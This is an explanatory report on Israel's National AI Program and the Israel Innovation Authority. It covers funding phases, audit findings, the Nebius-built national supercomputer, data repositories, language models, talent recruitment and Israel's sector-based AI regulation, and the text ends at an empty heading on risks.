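# The Israel Innovation Authority and Israel's National AI Program

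## The Innovation Authority and the first national AI plans, 2018 to 2021

The Israel Innovation Authority is the public agency that funds industrial research and development in Israel, mainly through grants to companies. Since 2021 it has also been a leading partner in the National AI Program (the Program), which pays for computing power, data, Hebrew and Arabic language tools, academic research and training. The government has approved about NIS 1 billion for the Program in two phases, roughly $300 million at the exchange rates of the time. The Innovation Authority carries out much of the Program but shares its governance and the work with two ministries, the defence research directorate and the committee that budgets for Israel's universities. Since 2025 a separate National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office has led national AI policy.

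This division of labour affects both how Israel handles the risks of AI and how fast it develops the technology. The Innovation Authority, which has the grant budget and the industry contacts, has a legal duty to promote growth, while the government made a ministry responsible for writing AI regulation policy.

### Legal status, purpose and budget

The Innovation Authority is a statutory corporation, which means that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created it by law and that it can hold rights and take on obligations in its own name. Its legal basis is the *Encouragement of Research, Development and Technological Innovation in the Industry Law* (1984), which the Authority publishes in English translation. For decades the Office of the Chief Scientist, a unit of the economy ministry, ran the state's grant programs. In July 2015 the Knesset amended the law to replace that office with the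 Authority, according to *New R&D Law*, a note by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande. At first the Authority stayed close to the economy ministry. Under the law as of January 2025, its parent ministry is the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology (the Ministry of Innovation), and the ministers of innovation and finance are jointly responsible for carrying out the law.

The Israel Innovation Authority calls itself independent and impartial in *Powering Israel's Innovation Future*, but the law limits its independence. The Authority must follow government resolutions in its field and any written policy of the innovation minister. Officials hold five of the eight seats on its council, including the Chief Scientist for Innovation, who chairs it. When the council creates or changes a funding program, either minister can block the decision with a reasoned objection, normally within 21 working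 days.

The law gives the Authority five purposes, and all of them are economic:

- jobs in industry, and the recruitment of scientific and technical staff;
- "surplus yield", meaning the benefit that research brings to the economy beyond what the firms doing it earn;
- a science-based industry that uses and extends the country's existing skills and infrastructure;
- growth, productivity and innovation, including in the outlying regions of the Negev and the Galilee;
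- a better balance of payments through exports.

Surplus yield is the usual economic argument for subsidising research, since a firm that cannot capture the full benefit of its research will do too little of it. The law's purposes do not include preventing harm from the funded technologies, though it provides for conditions on grants that protect the environment and enforce the minimum wage.

The Israel Innovation Authority's money comes from the state budget, under the heading of the Ministry of Innovation. In 2019 it had NIS 1.73 billion for grants, including NIS 175 million from other government bodies for shared projects. It had about NIS 334 million more for its share of Israel's participation in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program, and about NIS 172 million for its own operations.

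### How a grant works

The council first sets up a funding program with its own rules on who may apply, how much the state pays and what the recipient owes afterwards. Most applicants are companies, from first-time founders to established manufacturers, but some programs also accept university research groups or consortia of firms and academics. Technical evaluators review each application, and a research committee then votes on it. The standard committee has three members from the Authority, three ministry officials and three members of the public. Companies submitted 2,875 requests in 2018, and the Authority put NIS 1.7 billion into about 1,500 projects at 920 companies, according to its annual report for 2018-19, *Innovation in Israel overview* (2019).

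The Israel Innovation Authority says it covers 30% to 85% of a project's cost, and the recipient has to find the rest. The Authority takes no shares in the company in return. According to its page for investors, a startup repays the grant only once the funded project brings in revenue, through royalties of 3% to 5% of annual revenue until it has returned the whole grant with interest. For example, a startup that received NIS 1.9 million, the average for startups in 2018, might go on to sell NIS 10 million a year of the resulting product. At 3%, it would pay NIS 300,000 a year and clear the principal in a little over six years. If the product never sells, the startup pays no royalties, so the state carries most of the risk of failure.

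The other conditions keep the benefit in Israel. The company must do the funded research there, and it needs the Authority's approval to sell or transfer the resulting know-how abroad. For such a transfer, it must pay at least the grant plus interest, less royalties already paid, and at most six times the grant plus interest. The maximum drops to three times if the buyer commits to keeping the company's research jobs in Israel for at least three years.

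The Authority aims this money at fields that private investors avoid. *Appendix 1*, the Authority's account of its activity in 2025, reports that medical devices, advanced manufacturing and digital health received about 51% of its early-stage investment, compared with about 12% of private early-stage capital. Cybersecurity received less than 1% of the Authority's early-stage investment, compared with about 28% of the private capital. Private investors were already putting a lot of money into AI, so the Authority needed a different argument for giving it special treatment, which it made in its annual reports.

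### The Authority's early case for a national AI plan

The 2018-19 report, published in January 2019, has a chapter on what the Innovation Authority called the race for technological leadership. The Authority's staff treated AI as a general-purpose technology, a base for products across the whole economy, like computers, the internet and the smartphone before it. They warned that Israel's success in those earlier waves did not guarantee success in AI, and pointed to Japan, which dominated electronics in the 1970s and 1980s and then missed the internet. They noted that 17 countries had announced national AI strategies by late 2018 and that Israel was already falling behind.

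Although companies were already competing hard, the chapter argued that the state should fund infrastructure early in a technological wave, because computing power, data and basic research cost too much, and spread their benefits too widely, for any single firm outside the giants to provide. It acknowledged that this broke with the tradition of the Office of the Chief Scientist, which had been neutral between technologies and had judged projects on quality alone. The Authority would keep that rule for products close to market and drop it for AI infrastructure. Its chief executive, Aharon Aharon, told The Times of Israel for its article *Israel needs national vision for AI or risks falling behind* that the country needed a "massive national program". The chapter did not estimate what such a program would cost.

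The same chapter is the Authority's first extended treatment of AI risk. It covers mass unemployment, the loss of privacy and the fear of human extinction voiced by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, then presents the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that most short-term predictions about AI are wrong. The chapter endorses Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It does not discuss what a government should do about the long-run dangers.

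They named regulation, along with human capital, as one of two main obstacles "hindering development in the field". They used accidents with self-driving cars to illustrate a dilemma over liability. A regulator could protect the public by requiring a company to reconstruct how its algorithm reached a decision, or it could lower the bar so that useful systems spread sooner. They didn't say which the regulator should choose. They were firmer on privacy and wrote that every government should restrict the collection of personal data, although they also counted China's looser rules among its advantages in the AI race.

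A year later the Israel Innovation Authority turned the general argument into a list of four obstacles: too few skilled people, poor access to government data, no supercomputer, and slow-changing regulation combined with a lack of ethical guidelines. Some of the evidence was strong. An international index of 54 countries ranked Israel third for AI investment and 36th for infrastructure. Only about 700 of the state's thousands of databases were open to the public, and most of those were in poor condition. AI already accounted for 42% of investment in Israeli high-tech in 2019, so venture capital was plainly not in short supply. That year the Authority itself gave about NIS 415 million, close to a quarter of its grant budget, to 219 companies working on AI.

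The Authority now ran a centre with the World Economic Forum to help Israeli regulators adapt their rules to new technologies, starting with smart transport and digital health. It complained that rules often blocked startups' access to data unnecessarily. It also conceded that it was not always clear how an AI system reached its decisions, or who should answer for a critical error.

### The National Initiative, 2018 to 2020

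A national strategy was already in preparation when the Authority called for one. In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel, a professor and retired major general, and Eviatar Matania to write it. The two had earlier drawn up a similar plan for cybersecurity, the business newspaper Globes reported in *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* (August 2026). The National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, appointed them in May 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the State Comptroller of Israel, the state's auditor. The goal was to place Israel among the top five countries in core technologies, including AI.

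Fourteen professional teams and hundreds of volunteer experts worked on the National Initiative for about two years. They concluded that Israel's resilience in science, the economy, security and health depended on AI, and that the state needed one strategic response covering all of them. They proposed a NIS 10 billion budget. Netanyahu received a draft in May 2019, the head of the National Security Council received the final draft that December, and the report became public in September 2020.

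No government ever debated the plan. Globes blames the run of election campaigns, which delayed the plan until 2020, and the political upheavals that followed. The State Comptroller agrees that changes of government played a part but is more critical of officials, finding that the National Security Council failed in its duty to review the recommendations, set up an inter-ministerial team promptly and bring the matter to the government. The report lay untouched for two years because of administrative delays unrelated to its content. The two accounts are compatible, but the Comptroller's explains more, because elections can explain why the report was late but hardly why it was not put on the cabinet's agenda once it was finished.

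### The TELEM Forum and the Berry committee

The TELEM Forum was working on a second plan before the first became public. The forum is a voluntary arrangement in which five public bodies pool money for research infrastructure too large for any one of them to fund alone. The Comptroller describes it as a general forum for research infrastructure, while Globes writes that the Innovation Authority assembled it to pursue AI after the National Initiative failed. The dates support the Comptroller's account, since the forum's chairman appointed an AI committee in February 2020, seven months before the National Initiative's report came out.

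Each member has its own budget and constituency. The Innovation Authority represents industry, and in the Program it took on the computing infrastructure for scientific use. The Planning and Budgeting Committee of the Council for Higher Education funds the universities, so it took on scholarships and grants for new faculty. The Directorate of Defense Research and Development, part of the Ministry of Defense, took charge of a Hebrew and Arabic language model and infrastructure to train large models. The Ministry of Finance allocates the money, and the Ministry of Innovation leads on regulation.

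The Program later gained more partners. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists the National Digital Agency and the ministries of justice and foreign affairs as partners, with a central management unit and a scientific advisory committee. The Authority houses the TELEM Forum in its Technological Infrastructure division, which helps explain why outsiders often treat the Program as the Authority's. Formally, the Authority is one of several partners in the forum, which the State Comptroller found to have no budgetary authority of its own.

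Orna Berry, a former Chief Scientist and Google Israel executive, chaired the AI committee. It reported in December 2020, and the Telem Forum (2023) later published an English summary. Israel had climbed from 12th to 5th in an international AI index between 2019 and 2020, yet it scored badly on infrastructure and government strategy. The committee thought these weaknesses would eventually lower Israel's stronger scores. Israel had too few professors in the core fields of AI to train the people that universities, companies and the army needed. Without large computers and usable data, even the students it had could not acquire the skills, and good researchers were hard to keep.

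The remedy would cost NIS 5.26 billion over five years.

| Purpose | NIS billion |
|---|---|
| National computing infrastructure | 1.94 |
| Universities | 1.15 |
| Industry | 1.09 |
| Defence | 1.08 |

The infrastructure figure is the sum of NIS 1.08 billion for a supercomputer and NIS 0.86 billion for cloud services. The summary lists it as NIS 1.90 billion, apparently by mistake, since the total is correct only if the figure is 1.94 billion. Other proposals included scholarships of NIS 100,000 a year for about 1,000 master's and doctoral students, 30 equipment grants a year of up to $150,000 each, and language resources for Hebrew and Arabic.

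The committee's own summary lists regulation as one of the four subjects in its letter of appointment, while the Comptroller's list has the transfer of knowledge from universities to industry instead. The committee interpreted regulation narrowly. It wanted a single government body, perhaps the Central Bureau of Statistics, to map public data, license it and open it to researchers within the limits of privacy law. It also listed a heavy regulatory burden among the causes of Israel's low productivity. None of the 17 recommendations in the summary deals with safety testing of AI systems or liability for the harm they cause.

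Israel had not passed a state budget, so before the plan reached the government, the forum and the finance ministry's Budgets Division agreed on a smaller "first pulse" limited to supercomputing, language processing and part of the academic program. The rest was to receive its budget later.

### Resolution 212

That first phase became policy on 1 August 2021, when the Government of Israel adopted Resolution 212, a broader package for the high-tech sector with one section on AI. Half of that section covers funding and the other half covers policy.

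In the first half the government took note of the TELEM Forum's decision to start the first phase, with a budget of about NIS 550 million for 2021 to 2023, roughly a tenth of what Berry's committee had asked for. The money was for research staff and students in core AI fields, a national supercomputing centre open to the public sector, industry and universities, and language processing in Hebrew and Arabic. According to the State Comptroller, the approved budget included NIS 270 million for supercomputing, NIS 180 million for language processing and NIS 62 million for human capital, which left less than NIS 40 million for everything else. By the end of 2023 the forum's members had spent well under half of the total. The government never debated the full Berry plan or adopted it as a master plan.

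The Ministry of Innovation was to lead the phase's fourth component, a regulatory environment "that allows for the development of the fields". The wording follows the Authority's reports and the Berry committee in treating regulation mainly as something that can help or hinder the industry.

In the policy half, the Government of Israel put the innovation minister in charge of AI policy on regulation, data, ethics, civilian international cooperation and the use of AI in the civilian public sector. The minister was to draw up a national plan that took account of accepted legal and ethical principles, such as the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. An inter-ministerial team under the ministry, with the Innovation Authority among its members, had 180 days to submit recommendations, and the minister was to report to the government on progress once a year. The Ministry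 of Innovation and the Ministry of Justice eventually produced the regulation policy that resulted from this mandate.

Under its mandate, the ministry could propose a national plan but could not make the other bodies carry it out. The resolution preserved the authority of the Ministry of Defense and the independence of the Innovation Authority and the universities, and it left each TELEM member to lead its own part of the work. When the State Comptroller examined the arrangement in 2023 and 2024, no single body had overall responsibility for a national AI program, its budget or its supervision.

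## What the Program paid for and what it delivered, 2021 to 2026

Because no single body was in charge, the Program's results depended on each member of the TELEM Forum doing its part on time, and several members did not do so in the first phase.

### Two phases of funding

The first phase, from 2021 to 2023, had a budget of about NIS 550 million, or roughly $170 million at the August 2021 exchange rate. In February 2023 the government approved Resolution 173, which provided up to NIS 500 million for a second phase from 2023 to 2026. According to the full Hebrew text of the State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024), both sums were authorisations to commit, which let a public body sign contracts up to a ceiling and pay for them as the work proceeds. Money for a project can therefore be counted as committed years before anyone can use the result.

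The second phase started late. The partners did not sign the implementing agreement until September 2024, more than a year and a half after the government's decision, and they moved the phase to 2024 to 2027. The State Comptroller of Israel expected them to commit only about 10% of the money in the first two of the four years the government had set. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced new areas for this phase, including AI in public services, a national research institute, army training for AI specialists and access to government data.

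Beyond the tasks that the forum's members took on at the start, the Innovation Authority is responsible for data repositories and recruitment from abroad, and the Planning and Budgeting Committee is responsible for technical staff at university computing centres. The National Digital Agency builds secure access to government data and works with the Ministry of Innovation on AI in public services. The defence research directorate was meant to build the infrastructure for training large models in the first phase but did not, and the Authority later took over the task.

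### What the auditors found

The State Comptroller's staff examined the first phase between June 2023 and March 2024 and published their findings in November 2024. The examination covered the ministries of innovation, defence and finance, the Innovation Authority, the Planning and Budgeting Committee and the National Security Council, with further checks at the National Digital Agency. For each part of the phase, the staff compared the budget the government had approved with the amount the responsible bodies had "realized" by the end of 2023.

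| Part of the first phase | Approved, NIS million | Realized, NIS million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Skilled workers | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

The overall rate of 40% overstates the phase's progress because the State Comptroller of Israel counted money as realized once a body had signed an agreement. Work worth tens of millions of shekels under those agreements was unfinished or had not started. The language processing figure includes a NIS 37 million contract that the defence research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Without that contract, the rate is 56% for language processing and 33% for the whole phase.

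Language processing also accounts for almost two thirds of everything the partners committed. They committed about NIS 82 million of the NIS 370 million for all the other parts, or 22%. Computing accounts for NIS 240 million of the NIS 330 million left uncommitted across all parts.

The Comptroller blamed weak leadership. After the change of government around the turn of 2023, the Ministry of Innovation worked only on particular issues and let its own national program lapse. The TELEM Forum had no power to make a slow member move faster. The war cannot explain most of the shortfall, since it began in October 2023, when the phase had less than three months left.

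### How the national supercomputer works

Israel's "national supercomputer" is a subsidised share of a commercial data centre, and took more than four years to arrange. In October 2021 the Authority and the defence research directorate asked industry for information on supplying the computing power, according to the Authority's later tender notice, *Large Models’ Training Lab to Accelerate AI Research*. They then settled on three facilities: one to train large AI models, one to test new data-centre technology and one for scientific simulations, such as climate models. The Authority founded the testing lab in 2024 and was still planning the simulation facility in April 2025.

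The tender for the training facility ran from 29 December 2024 to 22 April 2025, opening a year after the end of the phase that was supposed to fund it. Bidders had to provide at least 1,000 GPUs in Israel, each roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models at the time. The Authority offered a grant of up to NIS 160 million, covering 55% or 66% of the approved budget. In return, the operator had to reserve part of the computing power for Israeli companies and researchers at a discount, but could lease the rest to anyone at market prices.

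Four bidders competed. In May 2025 the Authority chose Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company led by Arkady Volozh, a founder of the Russian internet company Yandex. Nebius promised four times the minimum computing power and twice the required discounted capacity, according to the Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025). The Authority put the total investment at more than NIS 500 million, including NIS 160 million of its own. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, converted these sums to $140 million and $45 million.

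The announcement gave the machine's power as about 16,000 petaflops, a measure of calculations per second. Globes' *Nebius to build Israel's national supercomputer* noted that the number of GPUs was still undisclosed, which may be one reason later reports differ on the machine's size. Some put it at about 1,000 GPUs and others at about 4,000, and Globes used both figures in one article in August 2026.

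In October 2025 Nebius opened a data centre in Modi'in with 4,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which belong to the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 (Nebius 2025). The Jerusalem Post reported at the launch that a quarter of the centre would go to the Innovation Authority and that Nebius would lease the other 3,000 GPUs privately. The Authority confirmed the state's quota when it opened applications in January 2026. The scheme's terms, in the Israel Innovation Authority's *Usage Vouchers for R&D Labs*, set the quota at 1,000 GPUs every month. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) is less clear, because it refers to 1,000 B200s "over the coming years", which could mean a total to be used up gradually.

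The costs suggest that the grant mainly supports the discounted quarter of the GPUs, while Nebius carries the commercial risk on the rest. The Jerusalem Post reported a price of about $300 million for the 4,000 GPUs and $80 million for the building, far above the minimum of NIS 500 million that the Authority had announced. A quarter of the GPUs would cost about $75 million. If the Authority pays its full NIS 160 million, and this covers 55% or 66% of the approved budget, that budget must be between NIS 240 million and NIS 290 million, or roughly $70 million to $80 million.

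Companies receive 70% of the quota and researchers 30%. A company must be registered in Israel, generally do the work there, and use the GPUs to develop an AI product. It receives a voucher for 30% off Nebius's published market price. Publicly funded academic institutions receive 80% off, for research only. Companies must request at least 16 GPUs and research groups at least 8, for one to six months. The Authority's research committee approves every application that meets the conditions if there are enough GPUs. Otherwise, it ranks applications by criteria such as technological innovation and business potential.

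At an assumed market price of $4 per GPU per hour, sixteen GPUs running for a 30-day month would cost about $46,000, and a company with a voucher would pay about $32,000. A university group using eight GPUs for the same month would pay about $4,600 instead of $23,000. The discount may decide whether the university group can run its experiment. For a startup with venture capital, the discount is more likely to lower the cost of work the startup would have done anyway, although guaranteed access also matters when GPUs are scarce.

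The first vouchers were valid from April 2026, and the Authority has scheduled application rounds into January 2027. Neither its launch announcement nor its voucher terms include usage figures, so it is unclear how many companies have taken part or whether demand fills the quota. Those figures would help test the complaint in Globes that the machine is too small for industry and the universities. The quota is small compared with private plans. Nvidia and its partners, including Nebius, intend to install more than 200,000 AI chips in Israel by 2030, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Nvidia 'AI factory' announced in Israel with 200,000 AI GPUs*. If they do, a general shortage of GPUs will be a weaker reason to subsidise companies, but universities will still struggle to pay market prices.

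The long delay's one advantage was that Israeli users got newer chips than the state could have bought in 2022. But they had no national facility during the years when large language models changed the field.

### Data repositories

AI developers need data as well as computing power, but the records in a field are often scattered among ministries, hospitals, companies and universities. In July 2025 the Authority offered grants of up to NIS 44 million to organisations that would combine these records and open them to researchers and companies. Its partners were the economy and agriculture ministries and the Tkuma Administration, which is rebuilding the communities around Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023. The Authority's *Israeli Government Invests NIS 44 Million to Establish Data Repositories* (2025) lists six eligible fields: health, advanced manufacturing, climate, agriculture, food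 technology, and defence and high-tech.

The Authority received 16 applications and announced the winners in December 2025. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Israel Unveils National Data Infrastructure* (2025) gives the number of approved projects as five in one place but lists six. Two are agricultural, one in the north and one near Gaza. The other four are medical:

- a cancer repository led by the Hadassah Medical Center;
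- a second cancer repository led by the Sheba medical centre;
- clinical and protein data from 2,000 emergency patients, which the diagnostics company MeMed will collect;
- data on obesity treatment and Parkinson's disease from Clalit, a health maintenance organisation.

None of the listed projects is mainly about manufacturing, climate, food technology or defence. The awards fund repositories that the winners still have to build.

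Medical data also carries the greatest privacy risk. The Israel Innovation Authority acknowledged in its April 2025 program document that combining databases makes it easier to identify people, even with their names removed. To reduce this risk, Sheba's project will use federated learning, in which each institution trains the model on its own records and shares the resulting model updates but not the records.

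For government data, the National Digital Agency is to build "virtual research rooms" on the state's cloud system, following a model that about twenty Israeli health organisations already use. Officials approve a study plan, remove identifying details from the data and load it into an isolated environment where the researchers work. After a check for leaks, the researchers can take out statistics or a trained model, but never the raw data, and the room is deleted at the end. This reduces the risk of identification but doesn't remove it, so privacy law generally still applies to the results. The agency aims to have a version that every ministry can use in 2027.

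### Hebrew and Arabic language models

When the Program began, the case for public money was strongest in Hebrew language processing. The Authority estimated that a good language model would need an initial investment of at least tens of millions of dollars, and Hebrew has too few speakers for a private company to earn that back. Hospitals and ministries held large collections of Hebrew text that existing software handled badly.

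The main project is a NIS 37 million contract from December 2023 for an international company to develop a Hebrew and Arabic model for the defence research directorate. The State Comptroller of Israel reported that the first model was due by mid-2025. In April 2025 the Authority said the result would be an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. That was small for a language model in 2025. The Program also planned models for translation and transcription, and dozens of open databases and software components.

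Accounts of what happened to the Hebrew model conflict. Globes reported in August 2026 that the partners had spent millions of shekels on it before shelving it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. But the defence research directorate signed its contract a year after that launch, and Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for Israel's AI lag* dates the start of work on the model to the end of 2023. The partners may have dropped an early project and begun another, or the August 2026 article may have the date wrong.

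It is also unclear whether the company delivered the model. The Israel Innovation Authority's January 2026 review of the Program's past year listed data, recruitment and sandbox projects but no language model, though the Authority was not responsible for that part. By August 2026 the new National AI Directorate was inviting proposals for an Israeli model. Commercial models now handle Hebrew much better than they did in 2021, so the original argument is somewhat weaker. An open model would still be useful to a hospital that cannot send patient records to a foreign company.

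### Scholarships and recruitment from abroad

The Planning and Budgeting Committee awarded about 50 scholarships from 2021 to 2023, although Orna Berry's committee had recommended about 1,000. The State Comptroller of Israel also found that the Planning and Budgeting Committee had not carried out two larger items in the partners' agreement: NIS 24 million to hire university faculty and NIS 20 million for research grants. These items total NIS 44 million, which would leave NIS 18 million of the NIS 62 million budget for skilled workers, but the auditors counted NIS 34 million as realized. The agreement may have included money from outside that budget.

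The faculty money matters most in the long run, because a shortage of professors limits how many research students a university can take. The Program's later plan was for about 260 scholarships over seven years. The Israel Innovation Authority counts them from 2019, two years before the Program began, so some of them cannot have resulted from the Program.

Since training an AI expert takes about ten years, the Authority also tried to recruit people who already had the skills. In December 2024 the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) approved NIS 7 million for three groups of recruiters, led by the staffing company Nisha Hitech and the non-profits Gvahim and ScienceAbroad. The groups were to bring at least 200 experts to Israel within three years, including returning Israelis, people entitled to immigrate under the Law of Return and other foreigners. The grant works out to about NIS 35,000 a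 person, which is enough to help with recruitment and relocation but far too little to influence salaries. The Authority hoped that the recruiters would continue without state money once they had set up their networks.

A later scheme has a budget of NIS 5 million and adds the immigration ministry and the National AI Directorate as sponsors. According to CTech's *Facing talent shortage*, it has one track for immigrants and returning Israelis and another to persuade multinational companies to open research centres in Israel. Grants cover 50% to 70% of the cost of recruitment programs of up to NIS 1 million, and usually 30% to 50% of the cost of larger ones. Organisations that meet their targets get a further 10%. The scheme's sponsors estimated the immediate shortage at about 2,400 skilled AI workers, so even if the first scheme had fully succeeded, it would have filled about 8% of the gap.

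### Targets and results

The April 2025 program document ends with a list of targets and dates. The table compares five of them with what had happened by late 2026.

| Area | Target and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Infrastructure with thousands of GPUs, 2025 | Nebius opened a site with 4,000 GPUs in October 2025. The state's quota is 1,000, with vouchers valid from April 2026. |
| Data | One to three repositories in operation, 2027 | The Authority chose six projects in December 2025. |
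| Language | One model for Hebrew and one for Arabic, 2025 | The defence research directorate signed a contract in December 2023. Delivery is unclear. |
| Scholarships | About 260 over seven years | The Planning and Budgeting Committee awarded about 50 in 2021 to 2023. |
| Recruitment | Hundreds more AI experts in high-tech, 2027 | The Authority funded recruiters to bring at least 200. The number of arrivals is unclear. |

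Computing is the clearest success, but the Program met its target of "thousands" of GPUs only if the count includes those that Nebius leases at market prices. The language target was ambiguous from the start, because the main text of the same document promises a single model for both languages. The data work has the best chance of finishing on time, since only one of its six projects has to be running by the end of 2027.

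Several other targets on the list were dated 2023 or 2024, before the Authority published the document, and at least some of them, including the testing lab, were already complete by then. Counting them would overstate how often the Program met its deadlines.

Most of the targets also measure whether something exists rather than whether it helps anyone. The list has no target for how many companies train models on the supercomputer, or for how many scholarship holders stay in Israeli research. The Comptroller had already criticised the Authority and the Planning and Budgeting Committee for having no information on what the scholarships achieved. One of the few targets for use is a modest five applications a year for Authority grants from projects that use the scientific computing facility.

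The broadest target was to keep Israel in the top ten "in various indices", and whether Israel met it depends on the index. In the Oxford index of governments' readiness for AI, Israel fell from 20th in 2020 to 30th in 2023. In the Tortoise index, which compares countries' investment, innovation and use of AI, it fell from fifth in 2021 to ninth in 2024. Its lowest rankings in the 2024 Tortoise index, which predates the supercomputer's opening, were in the areas where the state has most influence: 26th for infrastructure, 32nd for government strategy and 65th for the operating environment.

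## Regulation and AI risk under the Program, 2021 to 2026

The Program's work on regulation also ran late. The inter-ministerial team had 180 days to recommend an AI policy, but the Ministries of Innovation and Justice did not publish a draft for comment until November 2022. They published the final paper in December 2023, 28 months after Resolution 212. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the paper became Israel's official AI policy when Ofir Akunis, then innovation minister, endorsed it. The paper leaves AI rules to the regulator of each field, such as finance or health, and advises against a general AI law for now.

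### The policy of December 2023

The ministries call their approach responsible innovation. In *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an English summary of the paper, the Ministry of Innovation describes innovation and ethics as goals that support each other. It gives regulators six principles:

- Each sector's regulator decides whether its field needs AI rules, and the government periodically reviews whether a general law has become necessary.
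- Israeli rules should match those of leading countries and international organisations as far as possible.
- The strictness of a rule should depend on the risk of the particular use, weighed against its benefits.
- Rules should develop gradually, with pilots and sandboxes to test them.
- Regulators should prefer "soft" tools where possible, such as voluntary standards and self-regulation.
- Regulators should consult industry, especially small firms, as well as academics, civil society and the public.

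A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants is already subject to discrimination, privacy and consumer protection law. But a model can discriminate even without data on applicants' ethnicity, because a postal code can stand in for it. Under the policy, the banking regulator would find out how banks use such models and judge whether existing law deals with the problem. It would consider a new measure only after that, probably starting with guidance. A system that recommends films might need no new rule.

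The paper covers seven problems: discrimination, human oversight, unexplained decisions, undisclosed use of AI, safety, liability and privacy. The ministries call them "challenges" because they want regulators to weigh benefits along with risks. For instance, a duty to explain each decision would expose errors but could also be expensive and reveal trade secrets. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's program document of April 2025, one of the main concerns behind the policy was that excessive regulation would reduce the benefits of new technology.

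The policy also recommends ethical principles adapted from those of the OECD. They are not binding, and the Ministry of Innovation added that nobody should use them to interpret the law. The OECD's first principle covers inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and the Israeli version adds "Israeli leadership in innovation".

The paper covers only the private sector. It leaves to future work the implications of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) and frontier AI (the most capable of these models).

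### The knowledge centre

The Ministry of Innovation founded a knowledge and coordination centre in early 2024 to prevent the contradictions and gaps that may arise if every regulator makes its own rules. The centre helps regulators decide whether they need AI rules, advises the government, publishes guidance and represents Israel in international discussions of regulation. The Ministry of Justice gives it legal advice.

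The State Comptroller of Israel praised the ministry for setting up the centre. But in April 2025, more than a year after the centre was founded, the Israel Innovation Authority wrote that it still needed more civil servants with relevant expertise. The centre also has no power over the regulators it coordinates. The Program planned to support it with a forum of regulators and a public forum, each meeting four times a year, and with a group of outside experts. According to the OECD, the experts' task is to help develop a government strategy for the safe use of AI.

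### Laws and court rulings

According to the 2026 guide to Israeli AI law by the legal directory Legal 500, Israel had no general AI law in 2026, and several bills on deepfakes had not passed. *Artificial Intelligence Law in Israel* (Azaria, Brook and colleagues, 2025) lists two bills before the Knesset, one of which would amend the Penal Code to cover deepfakes.

The Knesset then made a narrow exception for elections. In June 2026 its constitution committee debated requiring labels on campaign material that presents a digitally created or altered person, place, event or document as real. Dean Livneh, the acting director of the Central Elections Committee, told members that anyone with a phone could now fake an announcement that the polling stations had closed, the news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) reported. Some members demanded a substantial penalty. The committee's chairman, Simcha Rothman,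 wanted a narrow definition because the bill created a criminal offence.

The Knesset approved the elections law in July, according to Israel National News's *Knesset approves Elections Law for the 26th Knesset* (2026). The labelling duty applies to material first published from 26 July 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*. Israelinfo (2026) reported that the duty covers images and sound generated wholly or partly by AI, and that the label can be text, a graphic or a spoken warning.

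The body in charge of elections identified a specific danger and obtained a specific rule, which is roughly how sectoral regulation should work. Achiya Schatz of FakeReporter, an Israeli group that monitors disinformation, argued in a commentary for the news site ynet (2026) that the rule was too narrow, because a label helps with a fake video but not with a campaign that uses AI to find each voter's weaknesses and tailor messages to them. The Knesset's research centre had just warned that AI makes it easy to create thousands of fake accounts and spread personalised false news (ynet, 2026).

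In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in a case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan that relying on AI output without a human check is professional negligence or an administrative flaw. According to Legal 500, the court also barred authorities from letting automated systems make decisions that affect individual rights. The ruling is stricter than the 2023 policy, which covers only private companies and warns that mandatory human oversight is not always possible or desirable.

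Other guidance is still non-binding. In April 2025, the Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidance on how privacy law applies to AI. Legal 500 dates the government's guide to responsible AI use in the public sector to May 2026, although the Program's target for such guidance was 2025.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some existing rules so that companies can test a technology and the regulator can learn from the results. The Ministry of Innovation, the Innovation Authority, the Ministry of Justice and the Regulation Authority share the task of setting them up. The Israel Innovation Authority's program document describes the procedure:

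1. The partners choose a field in which companies are clearly interested, barriers such as regulation hold back the technology, and successful products could earn a lot of money.
2. They check the financial potential and look for advantages that Israel has over other countries.
3. They narrow the field to one problem, identify the rules that stand in the way, and examine whether the law allows regulators to relax them and on what terms.
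4. They bring in the regulators and companies. For a large project, the relevant ministry sets up a unit to run it.
5. The companies run trials of increasing difficulty for about two years.
6. Throughout the trials, the regulator compares the actual risks and benefits with its predictions and tests ways of managing the risks.

The Authority gives the example of self-driving public transport. A trial might begin with buses on a closed site, move to a quiet route and end in ordinary traffic. The regulator would wait for good results at each stage before allowing the next. By the end, the companies would have a better product and the regulator would have evidence for a permanent rule.

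The Israel Innovation Authority contrasts Israel's approach with the European Union's AI Act, whose sandboxes it describes as final testing and certification of mature products shortly before sale. Israel wants to start in early research and development so that its companies gain an advantage over foreign competitors. Article 57 of the Act also allows companies to develop and train systems in a sandbox, so the two approaches differ less than the Authority's description suggests, but Israel's gives more weight to commercial advantage.

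That emphasis affects which risks regulators study. The procedure requires safeguards for the public during a trial, but the likely harm from a technology is not a criterion for choosing the field. A risky use of AI with a small market, such as software that decides who receives welfare payments, would probably not qualify. Regulators would therefore collect the best evidence on the technologies that companies most want to sell.

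The Program aimed to have one or two sandbox initiatives by 2026, and the Authority included sandbox projects in its January 2026 review.

### The risks in the Program's plans

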